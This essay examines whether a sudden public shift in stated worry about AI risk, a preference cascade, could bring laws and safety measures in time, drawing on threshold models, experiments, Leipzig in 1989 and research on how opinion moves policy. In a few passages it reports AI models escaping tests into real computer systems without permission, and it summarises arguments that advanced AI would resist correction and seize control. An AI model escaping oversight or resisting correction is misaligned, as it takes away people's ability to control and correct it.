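# Preference cascades in opinion about AI risk, and whether they come too late to prevent a catastrophe

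## What a preference cascade is, and what the claim about AI says

A preference cascade is a rapid change in what people say in public that begins when people who have hidden a view see others voice it. Commentators applied the term to AI in the week of 8 September 2026. That Tuesday, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation on the social platform X and wrote that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. One commentator wrote that people had already begun to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon had turned this cascade into an avalanche.

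Calling a change in opinion a preference cascade implies that the people who speak up held the view before they said it. That may be wrong, and it matters because opinions people already hold can surface in days, while persuading a country usually takes years. But even after a very fast change in what people say, laws and safety measures still have to be put in place, and an AI catastrophe may happen first.

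### The silent classroom

Suppose most of the students in a lecture are lost and want the lecturer to slow down, but no one raises a hand when the lecturer pauses for questions. Their private opinion is that the lecture is too fast. By sitting there calmly, they give the lecturer and one another the impression that the pace is fine, and that is their expressed opinion. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) defined a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, and a public preference as the one the person conveys to others. Kuran called the sum of public preferences "public opinion". Newspapers use the same term for poll results, and an anonymous poll is closer to a secret ballot, so "expressed opinion" is a clearer term for what people say in front of others.

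Suppose the lecturer asks "All clear?" and a lost student nods. This is preference falsification, which means stating a view other than one's own because of perceived social pressure. A student who keeps quiet is only withholding a view, which is milder, though the rest of the room learns just as little from it. In Kuran's account, each person weighs the reputation they would gain by taking a side against the discomfort of betraying what they think. That discomfort is why falsification can end abruptly. Kuran said in an interview with Yascha Mounk that people who falsify their preferences dislike doing it, so they have a reason to stop as soon as honesty is safe enough.

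Each student also sees that nobody else has a hand up and wrongly concludes that the others understand and that they alone are lost. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Miller's review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) defines it as a situation in which the members of a group systematically misjudge their peers' attitudes, feelings or private behaviour. The members are confident in these misjudgments, rather than unsure what their peers think. To measure the error, researchers compare what members think, on average, with what they believe the others think. The psychologist Daniel Katz found an early case in a survey of American college students, published in 1931. Most white fraternity members said privately that they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, yet they consistently voted to keep them out, because those in favour believed they were outnumbered.

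The classroom might correct itself through anonymous polling. A teacher writing in the Mississippi Free Press described asking students to answer by phone or laptop, before they could know how anyone else had answered. The responses revealed confusion that no one had raised a hand to admit. If a lecturer then emails each student separately to say that most of the class is lost, every student knows it, but none can be sure that the others do. If the lecturer puts the figure on the screen instead, everyone sees it and sees everyone else seeing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls the first case mutual knowledge and the second common knowledge, which means that everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge is more useful to someone who will speak only if others do, because it lets them expect that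 others will feel free to speak too.

A cascade can also start without a poll. One student says, "I'm lost, could you go back?" A second, who would not have gone first, now finds it easy to agree, and that brings in a third who needed to hear two others first. Everyone has a threshold, the share of others who must speak before they will. Within a minute, students who looked content are asking for a slower lecture, though nobody understands the material any less than before. Kuran proposed this mechanism to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised even the people who led them. A government can look secure while most of its subjects privately want it gone, and a small event can then bring it down. Afterwards the fall looks inevitable because the grievances are now public.

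At least one sign suggests that something similar happened among people worried about AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One of its online supplements, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, disagrees with people who advised the worried to hide their views and talk instead about lost jobs, bioterrorism or data centres' water use. Following that advice would come very close to falsifying a preference, though the fact that some people gave it doesn't show how many followed it.

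### Four things that look the same from outside

Someone watching from the back of the room can see hands going up but can't tell why. There are at least four possible explanations, and only one of them is a preference cascade.

People may have changed their minds because they saw new evidence, as students would if the lecturer wrote up an equation that plainly contradicted the last one. New evidence about AI appeared in the summer of 2026. Huamani reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, within about a week of each other, that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission. One of the companies affected was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. An employee of an AI safety organisation described the effect on their own views in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They had previously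 put the chance of doom at 5 to 15 per cent, without quite believing it, and had found the idea of an AI escaping from a laboratory test ridiculous. After the incident they came to see a serious loss of control as the default path.

People may instead be revealing what they already thought, which is a preference cascade in the strict sense. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects and is sceptical of the extinction warnings, reported that a substantial group of employees at the leading laboratories, though perhaps not a majority, genuinely hold views like Coxon's. The description fits only those who kept quiet until September and then spoke, not those who had been voicing these views for years, even if they have since found more listeners.

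A third possibility is that people are copying one another. A student who was following the lecture sees twenty hands go up, decides that the material must be harder than it seemed, and raises a hand too. Economists call this an information cascade. Copying can be reasonable, since twenty people may know something that one person does not. But the later copiers add no judgement of their own, so the opinion of a thousand people may reflect only what the first few believed. Politicians can also copy to avoid being left behind, and Lambert thought it likely that some of those who spoke up after Coxon were joining a bandwagon.

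Finally, people can come to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this an availability cascade. Each repetition makes the claim come to mind more easily, and people take that ease as a sign that it is true. Writing about the Coxon posts in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out that this process works equally well for true and false claims. The size of an audience is therefore not evidence for or against AI being dangerous.

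What would tell the four apart is mostly information about private opinion, before and after.

| Process | What happens to private opinion | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence persuades people | It moves once the evidence appears | Anonymous answers shift after an incident, most of all among people who know the details |
| People reveal an existing view | It stays where it was | Anonymous surveys from before the shift already show the view, and the gap between anonymous and signed answers then closes |
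| People copy others | It moves with the apparent number who agree | Answers change when researchers vary how many others seem to agree |
| Repetition breeds belief | It moves with exposure | Belief rises and falls with the amount of coverage, even when the coverage holds no new facts |

Surveys taken beforehand are much better evidence than recollections, because once a view is safe to hold, people have a reason to say that they held it all along. People may hide an embarrassing opinion even in an anonymous questionnaire, so researchers use list experiments. Half the respondents receive, for example, four harmless statements, and the other half receive the same four plus the sensitive one. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody has to admit to agreeing with the sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, then about 40 per cent of people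 agree with the sensitive statement.

Without data of that kind, the record supports only rough inferences. Lichtenberg compared Coxon's posts, which drew more than 100 million views, to those of two people who had earlier resigned over safety. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 made nearly the same complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million in its first 48 hours. The message had barely changed, so it cannot by itself explain the difference in reach. Repetition alone doesn't explain it very well either. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, authority figures warned about AI prominently and often, but *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that the warnings had increased public interest in regulating it.

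By September 2026 the audience had changed. It had heard about the escaped models and had turned against data centres, largely for reasons unconnected with extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cites, 77 per cent of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. Someone angry about a power bill may pass on a warning about superintelligence that they did not believe before and may not believe even now. The four processes also mix, sometimes within one person. The writer on the Effective Altruism Forum had found the case for extinction risk intellectually convincing in 2022, but had done little about it because it did not feel real. New evidence moved this person, partly by releasing a belief they already held.

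### The catastrophe in question

The warnings concern loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the argument in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. They argue that AI progress will not stop at the human level. Systems well above that level will very probably pursue goals, and with anything like today's methods those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Such a system would have reason to resist correction, because correction would interfere with its goal, and it would be better than people at planning, hacking and persuasion. They expect the result to be human extinction. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes seriously the possibility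 of lesser disasters such as AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure.

Humans could also lose control without any revolt by AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger that AI replaces people in the economy, government and culture, one role at a time. Institutions have served human interests partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need would fade. This matters for timing because such a gradual loss of control might never produce a warning shot, meaning a visible incident short of catastrophe that alarms people into acting.

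On either account the loss may be permanent, which sets it apart from most dangers that governments regulate. Governments can pass a law a year after a chemical spill and still prevent the next one, but this wouldn't work if people had already lost the ability to enforce laws.

How much time there is depends heavily on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. Better systems would then speed up the making of still better ones. Even without that feedback, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect something like a century of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that this holds even if computing power stops growing. Parliaments and courts would not automatically speed up too. If a working law came two years after a public alarm, one or two generations of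 AI models might be released in between at today's pace, and many more could be with automated research.

In September 2026, Lambert doubted that the loop would run so fast. He granted that AI was already superhuman at some mathematics, but said it lacked intuition and creativity, and that people still had to decide how a laboratory should use its resources. By mid-November, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, thought superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but said they might not.

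### The claim, step by step

The argument that a preference cascade may come too late runs as follows.

1. Expressed opinion about the danger shifts late and suddenly, because people wait for one another before they speak.
2. Law takes further time after that, and so does the enforcement that gives a law its effect.
3. AI capabilities may advance past the point of no return before opinion, law and enforcement have all caught up.
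4. A cascade alone, however large, may therefore fail to prevent a catastrophe.

Some of this claim is fact and some is forecast. View counts and politicians' statements document a sudden change in September 2026, but it is still unclear which of the four processes caused it, and so whether hidden opinion did. There are also records of how long governments took to act on earlier dangers, but it is a forecast that they will take as long over AI, since frightened legislators can act quickly. People can measure how fast AI capabilities have advanced so far, but the date when a system escapes human control is a very uncertain forecast. Whether a shift in opinion comes too late depends on that date, because after it people can no longer act.

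The conclusion follows if the earlier steps hold, but it does not rule out measures that need no new law or mean that catastrophe is inevitable. After the summer's incidents, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both said that they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails. Bensinger and colleagues wrote that AI had caught governments and voters "flat-footed", but still held that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert the catastrophe. The forum post has perhaps the plainest version of the worry. Its writer had once trusted society to react over five or ten years, but now took seriously the possibility of having between six months and two years. The writer could imagine coalitions forming and laws under discussion while the whole effort proved "far, far too slow", but still thought it more likely than not that the world would get off that path.

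## How sudden shifts in expressed opinion work: models and experiments since the 1970s

The idea that people wait for one another and then all speak up at once grew out of research on segregated neighbourhoods and riots. In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling modelled families who move out of a neighbourhood once enough others of their own race have left. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, he also suggested applying this kind of model to applause, jaywalking and attendance at faculty seminars. He found that the same group of people could settle at several different levels of participation. A seminar could stay full or empty, for example, because each person's decision to attend depends on how many others do.

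### Thresholds

The sociologist Mark Granovetter turned this into a general method in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He imagined 100 people in a square. One will start a riot alone, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to a person who needs to see 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person who needed to see one rioter is replaced by someone who needs to see two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Granovetter supposed that newspapers would blame "a crowd of radicals" in the first case and "a demented troublemaker" in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

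The general rule fits on one line. Write r(t) for the share of people who have joined by step t, and F(x) for the share whose threshold is x or lower. Everyone whose threshold is at or below the current turnout will have joined by the next step, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The process stops at a share r for which F(r) = r, because everyone whom that turnout could bring in has already joined.

Granovetter then tried a less contrived crowd, whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25 per cent. When the thresholds are close together, very few people join. As they spread out around the same average, the final number rises slowly to about six in 100, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A wider spread means a few more people are willing to join early, and past that point there are enough of them to bring in the rest. Someone watching the crowd would not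 be able to see such a small change in its make-up.

A riot can also fail to start when everyone is willing to join one. If all 100 people would join as soon as one other person did, nobody goes first, even though the average threshold is far lower than in the crowd where everyone riots.

Chance also affects how many people riot. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. About 37 per cent of those crowds will contain nobody willing to start, and another 14 per cent will contain one starter and nobody willing to go second. So about half of all crowds produce at most one rioter, while others from the same city may produce many. Friendship can change the result too. Someone who joins only once half the crowd is rioting will hold back when 48 people out of 100 have joined. But if 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd are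 among the 48, and the person counts each friend double, the share rioting comes to 52.5 per cent and the person joins.

All this makes shifts in opinion hard to forecast. One more person speaking out may be enough to start an uproar in a quiet population, and a protest that dies out is poor evidence that few people sympathised with it.

### Why people with a grievance keep quiet

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Kuran offered an explanation for them, most fully in the 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, which describes three things a person may gain by taking a side in public. The intrinsic gain is the benefit of the outcome, such as a better government. The reputational gain is whatever other people give or withhold in response. The expressive gain is the satisfaction of saying what one really thinks.

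The intrinsic gain is the reason anyone has a grievance, but it does little to make them voice it. One person's statement almost never decides the outcome, so most people will live under the same government whatever they say. Kuran therefore left this gain out of the 1989 model, in which each person chooses the public position y that maximises

R(y) + N(y | x).

Here x is the person's private preference, R is the reputational gain and N is the gain from integrity, which the later book called expressive. The reward for taking a side grows with the number of people already on it, and the discomfort of falsifying one's preference grows with the distance between x and y. This model suits an ordinary citizen better than a senator or a chief executive, who has some intrinsic reason to make a statement because it may well change what happens.

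The economist Gordon Tullock had earlier proposed a theory of revolution without the integrity term, in which people change sides as soon as doing so benefits them. Kuran objected that the Shah of Iran's supporters did not all desert him at once. Some held out at great personal risk even after he had fallen, which makes sense if publicly supporting Ayatollah Khomeini would have betrayed their beliefs.

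In a simple version of this model, private support for change runs from 0 to 1, the reputational reward for each side equals the share of people publicly on it, and integrity counts for as much as reputation. When a share S of the population publicly supports change, a person with private support x gets S + x from joining them and (1 − S) + (1 − x) from defending the status quo. Joining is at least as rewarding once S reaches 1 − x, which is that person's threshold. Someone at 0.8 therefore waits until 20 per cent have spoken up, while someone at 0.3, who on balance prefers the status quo, changes sides at 70 per cent.

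Kuran worked through the example of a ten-person society in *Now out of Never* (1991), an article on the collapse of communism in eastern Europe. The table shows two such societies, before and after one person in each becomes a little braver. The private support in the third column comes from the simple rule above.

| Society | Thresholds, per cent | Average private support | Share who end up speaking |
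|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 0.53 | 10 per cent |
| A, after | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 0.54 | 90 per cent |
| B, before | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 0.52 | 10 per cent |
| B, after | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 0.53 | 20 per cent |

In society A, the first person speaks regardless of what others do, so 10 per cent are speaking. The next two will each speak only once 20 per cent do, so no one joins. Then one of them has an infuriating day at a government office and will now speak at 10 per cent. That brings the total to 20 per cent, which is enough for the next person, who brings it to 30, and so on up to 90. Only the last person, who needs 100 per cent, stays silent. In society B, the same experience also raises the total from 10 to 20 per cent, but the next person needs 30, so no one else speaks.

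Even a perfect poll of private opinion would have recorded almost no change. Average private support rose by 0.01 in both societies, and B's average after the change equaled A's average before it. Polls of private opinion are still useful because they can show that many people hold a view they are not voicing, and therefore that a large shift is possible. But the size of the shift depends on how the thresholds are distributed, and its timing depends on when someone near the bottom of the list has that bad day. To predict either, a pollster would need to know what each person would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, which the person may not know either.

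By the same arithmetic, three of the nine people who end up speaking against the old order in society A privately prefer it. They used to support it honestly and now pretend to oppose it. Kuran thought this happened in 1989, when communist officials who had punished dissent began pretending to support the opposition. Expressed opinion just after a cascade can therefore overstate private support for change as much as it understated that support before.

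Kuran's book also discusses a slower effect at length. People who hide a view also have to hide the facts and arguments that support it, so everyone else has less to learn from. After a generation, many people who might have objected to an institution cannot, because they have never heard the case against it. Long silence may therefore mean that a great deal of hidden opinion has built up, or that it has faded.

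### Copying and repetition

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the theory of information cascades, in which people copy others instead of hiding what they think.

A game with two urns shows how an information cascade works. Urn A holds two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and urn B holds one "a" and two "b". An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin. People then take turns to draw a ball in private, put it back, and announce which urn they think it came from. The letter on a ball matches its urn two times out of three, so the first person announces the urn that matches their ball. If the second person draws the other letter, the evidence is even, and we can assume they go with their own ball. But if the first two people both announce A, the third should say A even after drawing a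 "b", because two draws outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have said A either way, so the fourth and everyone after them also say A, whatever they draw.

If the urn is really B, the first two people both draw an "a" with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and both draw a "b" with probability 4/9. Otherwise their draws cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong urn with probability 1/9 ÷ (1/9 + 4/9), or one time in five. A thousand people who announced their guesses in turn would be wrong that often, and would look unanimous, even though they would almost never be wrong if they pooled their draws. When the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt ran the game with real players in the 1990s, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which one was possible.

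Such agreement is also fragile. If the experimenter shows the room one extra ball, and it is a "b", the next person to draw a "b" has evenly balanced evidence and goes back to trusting their own ball. People who have just admitted to a belief they held for years have more evidence for it than two draws, so one contrary fact should move them less. How well a new consensus survives contrary evidence is therefore some evidence of whether people copied each other or revealed what they already believed.

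*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how an alarming claim can become more persuasive as people repeat it, a process known as an availability cascade. People pass the claim on partly because others seem to believe it and partly because doubting it would make them look callous. Activists whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs" try to start cascades on purpose. One of their cases is Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 an environmental group and a television programme warned that it could give children cancer. Parents panicked and the manufacturer took Alar off the market, although Kuran and Sunstein thought the fear was far out of proportion to the evidence. They accepted that similar campaigns can do good, since a neglected danger may also need someone to draw attention to it.

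Their remedies included a public database of scientific findings on risk and new government structures to insulate civil servants from sudden public demands. These are sensible if the main worry is another scare like Alar. But insulation delays the response to true alarms as well as false ones, and officials have to decide how much to have before they know whether an alarm is true. If the danger is real and there is little time to act, insulation may make the response too late.

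### Leipzig, 1989 to 1991

The standard example of a real cascade comes from Leipzig, in East Germany, where opponents of the communist government marched on Monday evenings. Susanne Lohmann's *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) studies 42 of these demonstrations, which came in five waves between 1989 and 1991. Turnout estimates vary, but they rise from several thousand on 25 September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October, more than 100,000 a week later and over 400,000 on 6 November, in a city of little more than half a million people. The Berlin Wall opened three days later.

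The night of 9 October mattered most. Many people in Leipzig expected the security forces to shoot, as Chinese troops had done in Beijing that June, but the forces held back. Anyone deciding whether to march the following Monday now knew that 70,000 people had marched and gone home unharmed. In Kuran's terms, the penalty for speaking had dropped for everyone at once.

Lohmann put more weight on what people learned from the marches. Marching took time and courage, so a large turnout was good evidence that discontent ran deep, and better evidence when the marchers were ordinary citizens than when they were known radicals. The demonstrations exposed how bad the government was, and once that was public the government could not last. Her account also explains why people stopped marching, which Granovetter's basic threshold model cannot, because in that model people who join never leave. Turnout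 in Leipzig fell sharply after the Wall opened, recovered in later waves and then died away, as one would expect if people march less once marching would reveal little more.

Fear and learning probably both played a part, and turnout figures alone can't separate their effects. It also helped the marchers that thousands of East Germans were leaving through Hungary, and that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government. Success also spread from one country to the next, and Kuran noted that each revolution of 1989 took less time than the one before.

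Leipzig shows that a few thousand dissenters can grow into a mass movement in only six weeks. It is a less reliable guide to how quickly a government can respond, because East Germany could open its border by telling the guards to stand aside. A demand for something like a new system of inspections would have taken much longer to meet.

### Experiments

Researchers studying historical cases have to guess at private opinion, but experimenters can measure it beforehand. The economists Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) did this in *Misperceived Social Norms*. They recruited 500 young married men in Riyadh, when Saudi husbands usually had the final word on whether their wives worked. The men came in groups of about 30 from the same neighbourhood. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but roughly three-quarters of the men underestimated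 how many others in the room agreed. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure.

Each man could then choose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had heard the true figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Three to five months later, the wives of the men who had heard it were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (16 per cent against 6) and to have had an interview for one (6 per cent against 1). The researchers found no clear difference in how many had such a job.

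This is some of the cleanest evidence that people act differently when they learn that others already agree with them, because the men received only a figure and no argument about women's work. But the effect was modest and far short of a cascade. Two-thirds of the men who learned that they were in a large majority still took the gift card. Each man learned the figure separately and couldn't be sure what his neighbours now knew, so a public announcement might have had a larger effect.

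Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a determined minority must be to overturn a settled habit. Participants, in pairs that changed every round, saw a photograph of a face and each proposed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group of 20 to 30 people soon agreed on a name. The researchers then had confederates propose a different name every time. They had used a mathematical model to predict a tipping point when confederates made up about 25 per cent of the group, so they ran five trials below that share and five at or above it. The minority failed in every trial below 25 per cent. In the other five, it won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the group. In one case, adding a single confederate was enough to turn failure into success.

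The 25 per cent figure has since become popular with campaigners, who should be careful with it. In the model, the tipping point depends on how many past rounds people remember, so it would be different in a different game. More importantly, the participants didn't care what the face was called, had no private view to hide and risked losing only a few cents. Centola and colleagues showed that a convention can flip abruptly once a committed minority is large enough, which supports the general shape of the threshold models, but not that a quarter of a country, or of a company's staff, is enough to change its politics.

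A third experiment comes closer to Kuran's problem, because its participants had a reason to want change. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) had groups choose repeatedly between two options and charged people for failing to match the others. The payments gradually changed so that more participants would do better if the whole group switched. Many groups kept to the old choice long after it had begun to hurt them. A threshold model correctly predicted whether a group would switch 96 per cent of the time. When participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, they set it so high that they stayed stuck in the old choice. Anything that gave participants a shared understanding that change would benefit them helped most groups.

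Threshold models predict well when the thresholds are known, and the experimenters knew them because they had set the payments. They also found that the people who moved first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more. First movers may not determine a cascade's size, though they get most of the attention afterwards. In computer simulations of Kuran's theory, the chance of a large cascade depended much more on how much of the population's behaviour the early followers could see than on the first movers' influence.

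### When politicians and experts speak

In the models so far, everyone watches everyone else, but on most political questions people get their cues from politicians, experts and journalists. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that elite opinion does much to determine which way the public moves. An elite message affects a person only if they receive it and accept it. People who pay more attention to politics are more likely to receive the message, but they are also better at rejecting it if it clashes with what they already believe. People answer pollsters based on whichever of the considerations they have accepted comes to mind first.

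More attentive citizens are more likely to hear a new argument but less likely to accept it, so the moderately attentive often change their minds most. To use invented numbers, suppose that 10 per cent of the least attentive citizens hear the argument and 80 per cent of those accept it. Then 8 per cent of the group changes its mind. Among the moderately attentive, half hear it and half of those accept it, which makes 25 per cent. Among the most attentive, 90 per cent hear it but only a tenth of those accept it, which makes 9 per cent.

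A general shift in opinion depends mostly on whether elites agree. If they do, attentive people of every persuasion hear the same message from leaders they trust and move together. If elites divide by party, attentive people accept their own side's message and resist the other's. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when the leaders of both American parties broadly supported the war, support was highest among the most attentive citizens, liberals and conservatives alike. By 1970 prominent liberals had turned against it. Attentive liberals had followed them, but attentive conservatives mostly had not. The least attentive liberals and conservatives differed much less.

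It is hard to tell whether politicians lead public opinion or follow it, because they watch the polls and may say what they expect voters to want. The gap between attentive and inattentive people is some evidence that leaders had an influence. If events alone had turned liberals against the war, the change would probably not have been so concentrated among those who heard most from liberal leaders.

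Party division also limits how far a cascade can spread. In Granovetter's example of friendship, people give extra weight to the people they know, and partisans do something similar when they count only their own side. A Republican senator who would speak out once 30 per cent of Republican senators had done so may not respond at all to 30 Democrats speaking out. The cascade then spreads through one party and stops, as the movement in society B stopped at the gap between 20 and 30. Expressed opinion changes dramatically within that party, but a law that needs votes from both parties may be no closer to passing.

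### Whether anyone can see a cascade coming

Critics complain that people recognise cascades only after they have happened. The theory can attribute a protest's growth to the release of hidden opinion and its failure to a gap in the thresholds, so it can explain either result without having predicted it. Past predictions have certainly been very poor. Kuran notes that the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure 16 months before the monarchy ended, and that three days before the Tsar fell in 1917 the British ambassador reported disorders in the capital, "but nothing serious". In December 1978, with the Shah about to leave, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa ran out.

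Kuran replied in a 1995 article that his theory predicts that such surprises will continue. If people hide their views, and nobody knows what it would take to make them speak, no observer can date a revolution in advance. He argued that this claim was testable, since a theory that accurately forecast revolutions, including their dates, would refute it. The Arab uprisings of 2011 were another surprise. That year, in Project Syndicate's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, Kuran argued that unforeseen uprisings are possible wherever repression stops people from saying what they want.

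This reply seems right about dates, but it answers only part of the objection, because many theories predict surprise. Revolutions might be hard to forecast simply because wars, harvests and the health of rulers are hard to forecast, even if nobody was hiding an opinion. Failing to predict an event also doesn't show whether people revealed an old view or adopted a new one. The experiments support the theory better, because researchers knew private opinion or the thresholds in advance.

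Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, complained that commentators who credited Twitter and Facebook with the Arab uprisings had drawn on Granovetter, Schelling and Kuran but left out important parts of their work. According to Slee, cascade theories are attractive partly because they are easy to simulate on a computer. A programmer can choose thresholds that produce a simulated revolution, but this is not evidence that people in Cairo had those thresholds.

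These models also may not apply to democracies, where critics of the government do not usually go to prison. Posner, in *Introduction to Activism*, finds Kuran's framework illuminating for China and Iran but thinks it is harder to apply to causes such as climate change or opposition to a war. Posner was one of more than 250,000 people who marched in San Francisco on 15 February 2003 against the coming invasion of Iraq. Between six and ten million people demonstrated in about 60 countries. The marchers had not been hiding their opinion, and their protests did not prevent the invasion, which began less than five weeks later.

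Secret ballots and anonymous polls bring some hidden opinion into the open in democracies, so the gap between what the general public thinks and what it says is probably narrower than it was in East Germany. Elections do this imperfectly, since voters choose between whole programmes and may never get to vote on the issue they are quiet about. Some people in democracies also still suffer for saying what they think. Sunstein reports recent conversations in which people said they had never liked diversity programmes but could not say so until now. These reports are weak evidence, because such claims are easy to make once the view is safe to express. Sunstein's stronger example is a man with a vote on his appointment to a job, who told Sunstein that he would be great at it but that of course he was voting against him.

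## How long earlier alarms took to become law, 1954 to 2001

Once people have said openly what they think, a government still has to act on it, and earlier alarms give some idea of how long that takes. But political scientists have argued for decades about whether governments follow public opinion at all.

### Whether opinion moves policy

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared American polls with American policy from 1935 to 1979. When both changed, they moved in the same direction about two-thirds of the time. They matched most often when the shift in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient, meaning people cared enough about it to vote or act on it. Page and Shapiro thought opinion was often a cause of policy, not just a result, but they warned against concluding that American government was responsive in general.

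But large shifts are rare. In *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (1988), the same two political scientists looked at 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. Opinion did not change detectably on 58 per cent of them. Of the 556 significant changes, only 13 per cent were as big as 20 or 30 percentage points, and those usually took many years. Polls like these can miss a preference cascade, so a politician who relies on them might think that the people who hold the view have only become louder.

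Page later came to think that such studies exaggerate the public's influence. Burstein's chapter *Public Opinion* explains that pollsters mostly ask about issues that matter to the public, which are also the issues on which politicians have most reason to do what the public wants.

Gilens and Page (2014) made the best-known challenge in *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific policy change, and checked whether the change happened within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, using the latter as a proxy for economic elites, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

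The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted what the government did when taken separately. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, their coefficients were 0.64, 0.81 and 0.59 respectively. When Gilens and Page put all three in one model, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups, but only 0.03 for average citizens, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. According to this model, a proposal had an 18 per cent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45 per cent chance if four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 per cent however many average citizens were in favour. The whole model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

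Critics replied that the affluent and the middle mostly want the same things, so it is very hard to tell which group politicians are listening to. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 1,779 proposals and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of them. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a difference that chance could easily produce. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies adopted. Proposals that only they favoured passed 37 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for those that only the middle favoured.

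*The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens, 2015) argues against taking much comfort from this overlap. People who get what they want only because richer people also want it have no influence of their own, and may lose when the two groups disagree.

In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) went further and argued that these data can't settle the matter. Gilens's earlier work looked only at proposals on which income groups differed by more than 10 points, and this filter can hide influence. If a government gives rich and poor equal weight, a proposal supported by 30 per cent of the poor and 70 per cent of the rich is as likely to pass as one with the reverse support. Someone who looks only at these two proposals will see that more support among the poor made no difference, and wrongly conclude that the government ignores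 them. The 2014 model doesn't use this filter, but its result depends on a correction for polling error that Enns thinks was almost certainly too large. When Enns treated the public as a single group, public opinion and interest groups both predicted policy to a similar extent.

The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the article with Enns in a blog post in May 2026. He wasn't sure that it changed the political conclusion much, since none of these data cover the very rich. That seems fair, but the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence at all now looks too strong. Gilens and Page also found that when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. This finding matters more for the question of timing, and it doesn't depend on the disputed model.

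### Why a majority may not get a law

In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook elementary school in Connecticut, the US Senate voted on a bill to extend background checks on gun buyers. Polls put support for such checks at around 90 per cent. The bill got 54 votes, a majority of the Senate, but failed because Senate procedure required 60.

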